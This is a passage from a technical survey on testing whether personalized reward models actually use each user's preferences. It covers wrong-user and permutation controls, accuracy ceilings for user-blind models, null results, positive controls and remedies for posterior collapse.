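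A positive difference can also be misleading. Suppose an encoder trained at $\beta = 0$ returns the same narrow distribution around 3 for every user. The scorer has trained only on latents near 3, where it gives the typical choice a probability of 0.8. For latents near 0, it gives the same choice a probability of 0.6. The difference is $\ln(0.8/0.6) \approx 0.29$ nats, even though the model treats all users alike. Replacing one user's latent with another's would expose the collapse, because the predictions wouldn't change.

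### A permutation test over users

When a developer gives each user someone else's data, the result depends partly on who gets whose. A permutation test repeats the reassignment many times to see whether the correct assignment stands out:

1. Compute $T$, the average log-probability of the users' held-out choices when each user has their own data.
2. Shuffle the user representations among the users and compute the same average again. All of a user's pairs get the same replacement, because choices by one person are not independent.
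3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times, and call the results $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Calculate $p = \dfrac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$

A small $p$ means the model predicts people's choices better with their own data than random assignment would explain. In a collapsed model, every shuffle gives exactly $T$, so $p = 1$.

The number of users limits how small $p$ can be. With three cat people and three dog people, 36 of the 720 possible assignments give everyone data from their own type, so even a perfect model would have a $p$ of about 5%. With four of each type, the minimum is 1.4%. Thousands of test pairs from the same few people would not lower this minimum.

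Shuffling takes almost no extra compute for a model with weights on shared rewards, since the shared rewards stay the same. A model that uses profile text requires another run of the language model for each new combination of user and profile, but 19 shuffles are enough to reach $p = 0.05$.

A model can also pass this test without using the user's preferences. If each user asks about one topic, the model may predict better with the user's own data simply because that data is on the right topic. Shuffling data only among users with similar topics makes the test stricter, but it still measures only whether it matters whose data the model gets, not how much the user's own data helps.

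### Scrambled profiles in a reward model

Hong and colleagues ran the most detailed replacement study of a reward model with profile text. Their evaluator, a language model that compares two responses, was trained on cases where a user of a Chinese AI assistant had asked for a new answer. Each user's profile covers feedback habits, age, device price, AI usage, life stage, region and schooling.

In one experiment, AI assistants answered 1,000 queries twice, once with the user's profile and once without. The evaluator preferred the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it didn't have the profile itself, and 54.8% of the time when it did. It compared the same pairs of answers each time, so its access to the profile caused the 7.7-point drop.

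Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift, so the remaining 43%, about 3.3 points, did not require the right profile. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user and not from the mere presence of profile text, but their results support this for just over half of the shift. Correct matching accounted for 66% of the effect among users who often give feedback of both kinds, but only 34% among those who give none. If the scrambled values came from other users, some of this gap may be an artifact, because people who give little or no feedback make up 65.6% of the users and a scrambled profile would often describe them correctly by chance.

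Nobody knows which of the two answers each user would have chosen, so the experiment measures the evaluator's sensitivity rather than its accuracy. In a second experiment, on 800 pairs with a known human preference, the true profile raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. A placebo profile with no real content changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facets changed it by 7.3. On pairs that differ in style, the reversal changed accuracy by 17.4 points, and changing the user's expertise alone changed it by 11.0. Geography had essentially no effect.

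This evaluator has clearly not collapsed, and its judgments change with the content of the profile. It is less certain whether they change correctly for each facet. A stricter test of whether its judgments fit the user's technical proficiency found a difference of −2.3 points over 258 pairs, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.34$).

### Similar users and matched records

The other profile studies test models that write or classify text, but their controls can also be applied to reward models. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) tested language models on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. The model had to pick such a reply from a list. For each of 41 users, it had a written profile and a small set of weights trained on that user's history.

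Zhang and colleagues replaced both with those of another user, at four levels of similarity: the most similar user, the third and fifth most similar, users near the middle of the ranking, and users near the bottom. Every replacement reduced performance. Performance fell most with similar users and partly recovered as the replacements became less similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two people can post about similar things and still find different replies convincing, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences when the users are similar but makes little use of a very different user's data.

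That is plausible, but the experiment is small. There were 133 test queries, so each query accounts for 0.75 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method put the right reply first for 22.6% of queries, compared with 16.3% without personalization, a difference of about eight queries. Zhang and colleagues had also removed queries that two non-personalized models answered well. This lowers the non-personalized baseline and makes any other method look better by comparison, even one using the wrong user's data.

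In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced single records instead of whole users. A record is something the user once responded to, together with the response. They tested a frozen text generator on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark of personalized classification and writing. For each record, they found records from other users that matched it in task, content, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date. They did not match on the response, which should reveal the user's taste.

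Their score compares how much each record helps. Let $\Delta^{\text{own}}$ be the change in the log-likelihood of the correct output when the user's record joins the rest of the profile, and $\Delta^{\text{other}}_k$ the change when matched record $k$ takes its place. The record's user-specific value is

$$\rho = \max(0, \Delta^{\text{own}}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0, \Delta^{\text{other}}_k).$$

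The maximum counts harmful replacements as zero. Without it, a user's record could score high just because the replacements were harmful. Liu and colleagues also give no credit unless the whole profile does better than no profile. A reward model could use the same formula with the log-probability of the user's choice.

| Data given to the generator | Quality index | Gain in log-likelihood per token over no profile |
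|---|---|---|
| User's own profile | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| User's records with the responses shuffled | 98.7 | 0.018 |
| Random records from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

With random records, the gain falls from 0.041 to 0.012, which would suggest that 71% of it comes from the user's own data. With matched records, that share is only 41%. The rest of the gain came from having relevant examples, whoever wrote them. Even 41% may be high for an ordinary system, because Liu and colleagues chose the profiles with a method trained to favor user-specific records. They also had to exclude the 12.5% of records for which they found no match.

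### How a random user exaggerates personalization

The wrong-user control usually replaces the user with a random other user, and Eldagla and colleagues use that version to compare reward directions fitted to different people. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined how far this control can be trusted. Their text classifier assigns new articles to one of 15 categories. It combines a frozen language model with a trained network that compresses six of a user's past news articles into eight vectors. They trained it with three random seeds and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users.

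| History given to the model | Accuracy | Advantage of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite with matching categories and text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| Similar user | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| Random user | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| None, in a separate model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |

The composites are artificial histories assembled from many other users' articles to resemble the user's own. The 10.1-point difference in the random-user control overstates the benefit of personalization, because about half of it comes from the wrong history lowering accuracy. A random user's history puts accuracy 5.3 points below that of the same model with its history removed. Compared with the model that learned to work without histories, the wrong history lowers accuracy by 7.9 points and the right one raises it by only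 2.3.

Most of the gap also seems to come from topic. Romanova and colleagues gave the model the six category labels from a history without the article text. The user's own labels beat a random user's by 8.7 points, which is 86% of the full gap. When the new article's category appeared in the user's history, that history beat no history by 9.7 points. When the category did not appear, the user's history was 0.7 points worse than none. When only the similar user's history contained the category, it beat the user's own history by 4.6 points.

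PRIME found the opposite ordering, with similar users as the most harmful replacements, probably because the tasks differ. A news article has one correct category, so another user with similar interests can supply useful information. But two people with similar interests can still disagree about which argument is convincing. A reward model's disputed pairs are more like disagreements over arguments, so the exact percentages from news classification may not carry over. Off-topic data could do damage in either task.

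Testing on new users reduced the benefit further. Romanova and colleagues trained on half of the users and tested on both halves. The advantage over a similar user was 3.2 points for users from training and 0.65 points for new users, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. For new users, the advantage over a random user was still 7.9 points.

A model can also learn to treat a history as an identification code. In another experiment, each user was assigned a similar user's history and kept it throughout training. Accuracy with these wrong histories was 78.9%, nearly as high as normal, and it fell to 76.1% when users got their own histories back. The model may have learned which answers go with each borrowed history, or it may have adapted to what the histories contained. Either way, the drop after replacement did not mean that the replaced history described the user.

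Removing the history can also exaggerate how much a model relies on the individual user. In a small test on movie tagging, with one seed and only new users, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history and 45.1% with none. But it was 50.1% with a similar user's history and 49.6% with a random user's. Having some history improved accuracy, but whose history it was made almost no difference.

Identifying which users benefit takes more data per person. The news test had only about five test articles per user. A tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total size of the random-user effects, but Romanova and colleagues found almost the same concentration when they reassigned the individual results to users at random. The concentration is therefore not evidence that personalization is strong for a small minority.

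For log-likelihood, a random replacement exaggerates the benefit even without any mismatch in topic. Let $p_v$ be the probability that the model gives to a user's actual choice when it has user $v$'s data. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_v \log p_v \;\le\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_v p_v\Big).$$

The left side is the average result with a random user's data, and the right side is the result with the average prediction. A random replacement therefore causes at least as large a drop as using the average. For the cat person and the dog person in the section on mutual information, replacing correct predictions with the average lowers the result by 0.53 bits per choice. Replacing the user with one of the two at random lowers it by 1.27 bits, because half the time the model gives high probability to the wrong choice.

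The random-user control still works as a test for collapse, because a collapsed model shows no drop however different the replacement user is. The exaggeration matters when someone uses the size of the drop to measure how much users benefit.

### A worked example

In this invented example, Ann writes code and likes short explanations, and Bo cooks and likes detailed recipes. Ann's similar user also writes code but prefers long explanations, while Bo's shares his taste in recipes. The random-user control swaps Ann's and Bo's data. Each number is the reward of the response the user chose minus the reward of the other, so a negative number means a wrong prediction.

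| User and pair | Own data | No user | Average user | Similar user | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: working over broken code | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Ann: short over long explanation | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Bo: safe over unsafe recipe | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Bo: detailed over brief recipe | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Correct predictions | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
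| Mean margin | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.90 | −0.28 |

The model gets three of the four predictions right with no user data, and Ann's data corrects the fourth, about the length of explanations. The random-user control flips three predictions, but two of those flips are errors introduced by the random user's data, so the number of flips overstates how much of the model's accuracy comes from personalization.

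One of the lost predictions is easy to recognize as damage. Everyone prefers working code to broken code, so the loss can't reflect a difference in taste. A developer can look for such damage by running the random-user control separately on pairs where all users agree, since any loss of accuracy there comes from mismatched data. The recipe pair is harder to diagnose because people disagree about detail. Only the comparison with no user shows that the model didn't need Bo's data to predict it correctly.

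The similar-user control flips the prediction only on the pair where Ann and her replacement disagree. It flips no predictions for Bo, although his data more than triples his margin on the disputed pair compared with the average user. Bo's replacement has the same taste, so the control removes the difference it should detect. Very close replacements can therefore make personalization look smaller than it is. The composites in the news experiment can have the same effect, since they may share the user's preferences as well as the topics.

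## Comparing accuracy with a user-blind model

Most papers on personalized reward models report how much more accurate the model is than a user-blind one. This comparison needs only held-out choices and two sets of predictions, but its result depends as much on the test set as on the model. Even perfect personalization adds little accuracy if users rarely disagree, while a user-blind model can hardly do better than guessing if the test set contains only disagreements.

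### The best score without knowing the user

Suppose a share $q$ of users prefers $y_1$ on a given pair. A user-blind model has to pick one winner for everyone. It is right for a share $q$ of users if it picks $y_1$ and for $1-q$ if it picks $y_2$, so its best possible score on that pair is the larger of the two. Let $d$ be the share of test pairs that users dispute, and $m$ the average size of the majority on those pairs. If people choose without error, the highest accuracy a user-blind model can reach is

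$$A_{\max} = (1-d) + d\,m = 1 - d(1-m).$$

When opinion splits evenly, $m = \tfrac12$ and the ceiling is $1 - d/2$. For Pets, with $d = \tfrac16$, this gives the 92% calculated at the start. For a test set of disputed pairs only, it gives 50%.

Personalization can therefore add at most $d/2$ to accuracy when opinion splits evenly, and less when people make errors in their choices. If users pick the response they like less with probability $\varepsilon$, a perfect personalized model scores $1-\varepsilon$ on a disputed pair and the user-blind model still scores ½, so the largest possible gain is $d(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon)$. On Pets, this gain falls from 8.3 percentage points without errors to 6.7 with 10% errors and 4.2 with 25%.

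If every type of user judged the same test pairs, a model that clearly beats the ceiling, the highest accuracy possible without information about the user, must be using such information. A model that scores below the ceiling may or may not be using it, even if it beats a user-blind model. User-blind models seldom reach the ceiling because they have to learn the majority's taste from limited data, so a personalized model might beat a weak one just by learning that shared taste better.

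### When one side is larger

Poddar and colleagues report 94.9% for their user-blind model on Pets, which is above the 92% ceiling for an even split. They explain that their datasets are imbalanced, so a model can score higher by predicting the larger group's preferences. Solving $\tfrac56 + \tfrac16 m = 0.949$, where $m$ is the majority's share, gives a majority of about 70%. Results on their disputed-only version of Pets support this estimate. The best user-blind method there, distributional preference learning, scored 70.6%, which implies 95.1% on the full dataset, close to the 95.0% it actually scored.

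VPL scored 100% on both the full dataset and the disputed pairs. The ordinary user-blind model scored 5 points lower on the full dataset and 37 points lower on the disputed pairs, although VPL had to learn the same personalization in both cases.

Averaging accuracy over user types instead of test pairs removes the effect of group size. A user-blind model that always sides with the 70% majority gets all of the majority's disputed pairs right and none of the minority's. Its average accuracy on disputed pairs is 50%, so a user-blind model can score at most $1-d/2$ overall, where $d$ is the fraction of pairs that are disputed, however uneven the groups are.

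With more than two users, the share of disputed pairs can be a poor guide to the ceiling, because a pair counts as disputed even if only one person dissents. Dong and colleagues also report how often at least 30% of users differ from the majority. Assuming that every user judged every pair, those two shares are enough to calculate the ceiling, or at least a range for it:

| Dataset | Users | Disputed pairs | Pairs with 30% or more dissenting | Ceiling if opinion split evenly | Ceiling from the actual splits |
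|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 51–67% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 57% | 74–85% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 76% | 85% |

For TL;DR, the 27% must be splits of three against two, and the remaining 22% are four against one. The ceiling is therefore $0.51 + 0.22 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.6 \approx 0.85$. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' measurements, in which the five annotators agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time. In Personal-LLM, users disagree on nearly nine in ten pairs, but a user-blind model could still reach about 80% accuracy.

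Some of the apparent disagreement among real people is also noise. Five annotators with identical tastes who each make a mistake 10% of the time would disagree on 41% of pairs, not far from the 49% in TL;DR. But they would split three to two on only 8% of pairs, compared with 27% in the data, so a uniform 10% error rate can't explain all the disagreement. Close calls, on which everyone is inconsistent, might explain much of the rest. A developer can separate inconsistency from taste by asking the same people to judge some pairs twice. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a user-blind model's accuracy and the consistency of users' own choices. They doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9.

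### VPL on two versions of UltraFeedback

The effect of test-set composition is easiest to see in the two-type UltraFeedback experiments of Poddar and colleagues and Kim and Kim:

| | Poddar and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of pairs | Only pairs that the two types dispute | No such filter described |
| Size | About 4,000 pairs, each judged by both types | 55,636 training and 6,042 test samples |
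| User-blind accuracy | 49.8% (GPT-2), 47.2% (Llama-2-7B) | 62.3% (3B), 62.6% (8B) |
| VPL accuracy | 74.8% (GPT-2), 76.4% (Llama-2-7B) | 62.4% (3B), 62.7% (8B) |
| SPL accuracy | – | 63.3% (3B), 63.7% (8B) |

Kim and Kim say they chose the winning and losing responses by the score for each type's favorite quality (helpfulness or honesty), and they don't mention removing pairs on which the types agreed. Their sample counts suggest they kept those pairs. The four-type training set has exactly twice as many samples as the two-type set, so each type contributes 27,818 samples to both. A filter for disagreement would normally keep more pairs when there are four types. Poddar and colleagues' filter did, leaving about 4,000 pairs per type with two types and 7,500 with four.

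A user-blind model can score at most 50% on the disputed-only set, so VPL's 74.8% can't come from a better shared ranking and is strong evidence that the model had not collapsed. The same score on Kim and Kim's data might not rule out collapse, because nobody has reported how many of their pairs are disputed. If both user types judged the same pairs, a user-blind accuracy of 62.6% implies only that the disputed share $d$ is at most 75%.

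A smaller share of disputed pairs reduces the visible gain, but it probably doesn't fully explain why VPL gained almost nothing. A model that gets 75% of disputed pairs right, as VPL did for Poddar and colleagues, gains $0.25d$ over guessing. At that accuracy, VPL's gain of 0.12 points with the 3B model would mean that the two types disagree on about 0.5% of pairs. But SPL gained about one point on the same data. Unless that gain came from a better shared ranking, the types must disagree on at least 2% of pairs, and VPL missed most of the available improvement. This agrees with the other evidence that VPL had either collapsed or learned little about taste in these runs.

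Small differences in accuracy, such as VPL's 0.12 points, could also easily be due to chance. If two models pick different winners on 10% of the 6,042 test samples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.4 points. The spread Kim and Kim report across random seeds doesn't include this uncertainty, because every seed used the same test set.

The ceiling can also show that a test set differs from its description. Kim and Kim describe Pets as including all four animals, and a user-blind model should score about 92% on a full set like that. Their user-blind models scored 57.5% and 60.7%. Either they tested mostly on comparisons between cats and dogs, or the user-blind models had failed to learn even that everyone prefers birds to rabbits. VPL's 99.7% would be less impressive on the full set, where a user-blind model could already score about 92%.

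A developer can avoid these ambiguities by reporting accuracy separately on disputed and agreed pairs. Accuracy on disputed pairs measures personalization directly, while accuracy on agreed pairs shows whether the personalized model has become worse at judging what everyone wants.

### Removing the personal part of a model

Comparing two separately trained models has another weakness: they usually differ in more than their access to the user. One may have more parameters, a better penalty or a luckier training run. Eldagla and colleagues designed a model from which they could remove the personal part after training. Their Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) gives each user weights on $K$ shared reward directions, as LoRe does, but splits those weights in two:

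$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from the prompt and response, and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions. The population weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is specific to user $u$. The entries of both can be positive or negative. Training fits $V$, $\bar w$ and every $\delta_u$ together and penalizes the size of the population part and the personal parts separately.

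Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a user-blind model with the same $V$ and $\bar w$. The per-user gain is the full model's accuracy minus this reduced model's accuracy. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of personalization, because the population part was trained alongside the personal parts and may be less accurate alone than a user-blind model trained from scratch. A separately trained baseline is therefore still useful when the gain is positive.

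Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on Community Alignment with 200 users, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. They fitted it with five values of $K$ from 1 to 20 and five random seeds. The per-user gain was −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about −0.07 percentage points. It was also zero within noise for users with at least 200 comparisons and for those with at least 250, so a shortage of data for the typical user doesn't explain the result.

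The case $K = 1$ is a useful check because the model can barely personalize its predictions. Every user's reward is a multiple of one shared reward, so a personal weight can scale the gaps between responses or reverse the whole order, but it can't reorder only some responses. The order reversed in 13 of 1,000 fits of individual users. The gain was again −0.0007.

The full RBD model was 3.0 points more accurate than the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings. All of that gain came from the population part, which had learned what these 200 people have in common, but a paper that reported only this comparison could have presented it as a benefit of personalization. A personalized model can also be less accurate than a user-blind one without having collapsed. LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the same existing reward model. It had memorized its training data, predicting 99.5%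 of the training choices but only 61% of the test choices.

The ± 0.0019 covers variation between fits but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of users and test pairs. If the full and reduced models picked different winners on 5% of the roughly 9,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy difference would be about 0.24 percentage points. A true gain of up to roughly half a percentage point would then be hard to rule out.

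Such a small gain could mean that the model predicts disputed pairs well but users dispute fewer than 2% of pairs. It could also mean that users dispute half of the pairs and the model gets 51% of those right. A developer needs to know the share of disputed pairs to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Own, other and global directions

Eldagla and colleagues also compared three reward directions on each user's held-out pairs: one fitted to that user, one fitted to another user chosen at random, and one fitted to all users.

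On both Community Alignment and PRISM, using a user's own direction instead of another user's changed accuracy by about 0.00. A random replacement tends to exaggerate the benefit of personalization, but there was no difference even with this control. The likely reason is that the users' fitted directions were all close to the population direction, so swapping them changed little.

A global direction was at least as accurate as a personal one. On Community Alignment, the full model scored 0.07 points lower than its population part alone. On PRISM, the closest comparison comes from the untreated condition of a later experiment, where the researchers removed only one of 4,096 directions from the data. The personal direction scored 54.2% and the global direction 57.3%. PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person, so a direction fitted to one user is much noisier than one fitted to a thousand users.

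The results for new users were no better. Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 Community Alignment users, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and fitted only $\delta_u$ for 60 others:

| Comparisons from the new user | Population part only | With a personal part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
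| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to the new user never beat using the population direction, and with 5 or 10 comparisons the adaptation seems to have fitted noise. The population direction beat the existing reward model by 2.9 points on people who weren't in its training data.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the frozen directions came from training in which the personal parts probably contributed nothing. If $V$ never learned the directions along which people differ, no choice of $\delta_u$ can express a new person's taste. The two null results may therefore have the same cause.

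### Why a null result needs a positive control

A per-user gain of zero could mean that differences between people don't affect their choices in this dataset, or that they do and the method can't detect it. To tell these apart, a researcher can add a known difference to the data and run the same method again. If the method doesn't detect the added difference, the zero gain on the real data is weak evidence that people's differences don't affect their choices.

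Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial users, each of whom likes some of ten concepts, such as diversity or confidence, and dislikes others. For each of 60 prompts, a language model wrote a high and a low version of a response for each concept, making 1,200 responses. The weights each user gave the concepts determined their choices between pairs of responses, 14,400 in all. The researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. They also tested the preference model on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so that it couldn't do well by memorizing which response wins.

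All the artificial users judged the same pool of responses. If each user had judged only responses written to suit them, a user-blind model could have predicted everyone's choices by learning to recognize tailored responses in general, and the control would have contained no disagreement between users to detect.

On one split of this data, the existing reward model scored 48.0% and a global direction scored 52.2%. A direction fitted to the user's own choices scored 91.0%, and the direction used to generate those choices scored 100%. The user's own direction beat another user's by 33 points on this split and by about 40 points averaged over four seeds. Each artificial user had 240 comparisons, a similar amount of data to Community Alignment, so the number of comparisons alone can't explain the null result there.

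However, the artificial users are easier to model than people. They never make mistakes, their choices are never close, and their preferences are linear in the embedding, as RBD assumes. RBD still matched only about half of them to their own planted direction rather than another user's. It could predict choices well without identifying the user correctly, presumably because some artificial users are similar.

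The second control used real PRISM data. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. They removed its component along one direction and put in a new component, which pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the rest. Its size was a multiple of the typical length of a difference. These are the results for a random direction with 15 comparisons per user:

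| Size of the planted signal | RBD accuracy | Personal direction | Global direction | Users matched to the right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% | 99% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% | 100% |

Directions for the concepts of confidence and fluency gave almost the same numbers. So 15 comparisons per person are enough for RBD to find a strong preference in PRISM's embeddings, and the global direction couldn't substitute for the personal one.

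The planted signal was very strong, though. If an embedding difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, its component along any one direction would typically be about 1/64 of its length. A planted component half as long as the whole difference is about 32 times that. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so this ratio is only a rough guide. The signal was also present in every pair, while real people disagree on only some pairs. Accuracy is about the same at 0.5 and at 4, so tests below 0.5 would be more informative, but Eldagla and colleagues report no results between 0 and 0.5.

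A more demanding control would weaken the planted difference until the method fails to detect it. It would also plant the difference in only a tenth of the pairs, or for only a tenth of the users, and flip some of the labels. This would establish a detection limit, so a null result on real data could be taken to mean that any difference is below that limit.

### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues say that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embedding represents in another form. They computed the embeddings with one frozen model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had trained to judge quality without regard to the user. The embeddings may preserve what most people agree on but lose some of what they disagree on, and no set of weights could recover that lost information. Fine-tuning the whole model, or starting from an ordinary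 language model, would test this.

The choice of data may also have affected the result, since the experiment used only the English-language part of Community Alignment, which may have removed much of the disagreement between countries.

Other studies do find gains from personalization. Dong and colleagues offer the most useful comparison because they ran the same methods on three datasets, and the gains were larger where the data left more room for personalization. The gain was largest on P-SOUPS, where users disagree on every pair, and methods differed by up to 36 points. On TL;DR, the only one of the three with real annotators, nearly all methods scored about the same, including the user-blind model.

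Their results for new users also look more encouraging than those for RBD. On Personal-LLM, a method called group preference optimization, which trains a network to infer preferences from a few examples, came close to the accuracy of reward models trained separately on each user's full data. It needed 30 to 300 comparisons per new user. The two findings are compatible because the users were so different. Personal-LLM's users were existing reward models whose preferences were always consistent, and each had a great deal of training data. RBD's new users were people who gave at most 50 comparisons.

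A one-point gain over a shared model is almost no evidence of personalization when the shared model has learned very little. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 TL;DR annotators into two groups with similar learned vectors and trained a reward model for each group. These models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. The paper gives only one overall score for the shared model, not one for each group, so the groups' pairs may have been slightly easier on average. All three models are also barely above chance, on a dataset where five annotators agreed with their majority vote more than 80% of the time.

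The clear gains in these studies come from simulated users with strong, consistent disagreements. Gains on real people's choices were about a point or less. These small gains don't show that real people have similar tastes, because the real datasets also have noisier choices and, in PRISM's case, much less data per person.

### A formatting fault that looked like success

Eldagla and colleagues found two faults in the code released with LoRe. The formatting fault described earlier, which marked every rejected response with brackets, raised held-out accuracy to about 98%. The corrected accuracy was about 59%, no better than the existing reward model's. The code also used an empty pair of brackets when a conversation turn had no rejected response, so the researchers discarded the 151 such turns out of 12,999.

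The other fault affected the baseline. LoRe's code was supposed to use the existing reward model's final scoring layer to guide training and as a reference. Instead, it loaded the model without this layer and took a column from an unrelated internal layer, so any comparison with that column would have been with an arbitrary direction.

The original LoRe paper reports higher accuracies than Eldagla and colleagues could reproduce, and the LoRe team told them privately that the formatting fault had affected those numbers. LoRe's published gains are therefore weak evidence that personalization works on real preferences. The fault was in the data-preparation code, so it doesn't count against weighted rewards in general.

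An accuracy of 98% should have looked suspicious, since people are probably not that consistent in their own choices. The per-user gain would have been a more specific warning, because it would have been zero. The shared directions had merged into one, so every user got the same predictions, and removing the personal weights would have changed nothing. Another check that takes little compute is to train a small classifier on superficial features such as length, punctuation and formatting. If it predicts the choices almost perfectly, the data contains a superficial cue that reveals them.

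### How diverse the users must be

The amount of disagreement among users in the test set determines how much personalization can improve accuracy. In theoretical work from May 2026, Kang asks how diverse users must be for a model to learn the shared reward directions. In this setting, a user submits a prompt, the system offers several responses, the user picks one, and the system refits the shared directions and every user's weights. The loss in each round is the reward of the user's best response minus the reward of the response the model ranks first.

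As noted earlier, the total loss stays bounded only if the users are diverse enough. Otherwise it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. A simple condition guarantees enough diversity. With $\lambda_u$ as the true weight vector of user $u$, the matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\lambda_u \lambda_u^{\top}\big]$$

must have full rank, which means that the users' weight vectors together span every shared direction.

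Pets shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $\phi_1$ be a reward for the ranking that everyone shares (birds first, rabbits last) and $\phi_2$ a reward for cats over dogs. A cat person has weights $(1, 1)$ and a dog person $(1, -1)$. With equal numbers of each,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has full rank. If every user were a cat person, all four entries would be 1 and the rank would be 1. Training could then add any error to $\phi_1$ and subtract the same error from $\phi_2$, and the predictions for cat people would stay perfect because they depend only on the sum. For a dog person who joined later, the reward is $\phi_1 - \phi_2$, and the error would count twice. Kang's theorems cover a fixed list of users and not newcomers, but the example suggests why a model that fits its training users well might be unable to adapt to someone new.

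The theory is less informative about how much data a real system needs. In Kang's bound, the number of rounds before the model stops making serious mistakes grows with the inverse square of a loss gap, the smallest amount by which a model that makes such mistakes predicts users' choices worse than the true model does. If users differ so little in some direction that the gap is ten times smaller, the bound is about a hundred times larger. A dataset could therefore satisfy the diversity condition and still be far too small. Kang also assumes that each user has one best response that beats all others by a minimum margin, which excludes the near-ties that make real preference data noisy.

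It isn't clear how much the diversity condition adds to the other assumptions. Kang's result for a fixed dataset, where the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, assumes continuity and the minimum margin but not diversity. Those two assumptions seem to be enough. If two models predict the same choices for every user in training, continuity implies that they have the same reward gaps, and the margin then implies that they have the same best responses. Diversity may therefore matter mainly outside the theorem's setting, for new users and for limited data.

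Kang's simulation used 10 users, 10 shared directions and 400,000 rounds. The total loss leveled off early, as the theory predicts, but the diversity condition held in every run, so the simulation didn't test what happens without it.

Computing $G$ from fitted weights is a weak check of the condition, because random errors in the weights almost always give the matrix full rank, even if the users are identical. The sizes of its eigenvalues don't help much either, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Eldagla and colleagues point out that in RBD, mixing the shared directions and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding users with known differences along a chosen direction, and checking whether the model recovers those differences, tests more directly whether the data are sufficient.

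## Remedies and what they repair

Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent posterior collapse in autoencoders, most of which act on the latent. A personalized reward model needs both a latent that varies between users and a scorer that ranks responses differently depending on the user's choices. A remedy can make the latent vary without making the rankings depend on those choices.

Zhu and colleagues collected results for several remedies on Yahoo texts. All of them use strong decoders except the one labeled "weaker decoder". The loss is in nats per text, and lower is better.

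| Remedy | Part it changes | KL | Information in latent | Active units (of 32) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual weighting | KL term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 328.6 |
| Cyclical weighting | KL term | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 330.6 |
| Free bits | KL term | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3 | 331.0 |
| Guaranteed minimum KL | KL term | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 330.7 |
| Batch-normalized means | KL term, through the encoder's output | 6.2 | 5.6 | 32 | 326.7 |
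| Extra encoder updates, with gradual weighting | Encoder | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15 | 326.7 |
| Weaker decoder | Decoder | 10.0 | – | – | at most 332.1 |
| Language model without a latent | – | – | – | – | 328.0 |

### Changing the KL term

Gradual weighting raises $\beta$ from near zero to its full value early in training, so the encoder can learn something before the full penalty applies. When He and colleagues raised it over the first ten epochs, their models still collapsed on both text datasets. Cyclical weighting, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2019, repeats the rise several times. Although both schedules give the encoder time to learn, neither encourages the decoder to use the latent.

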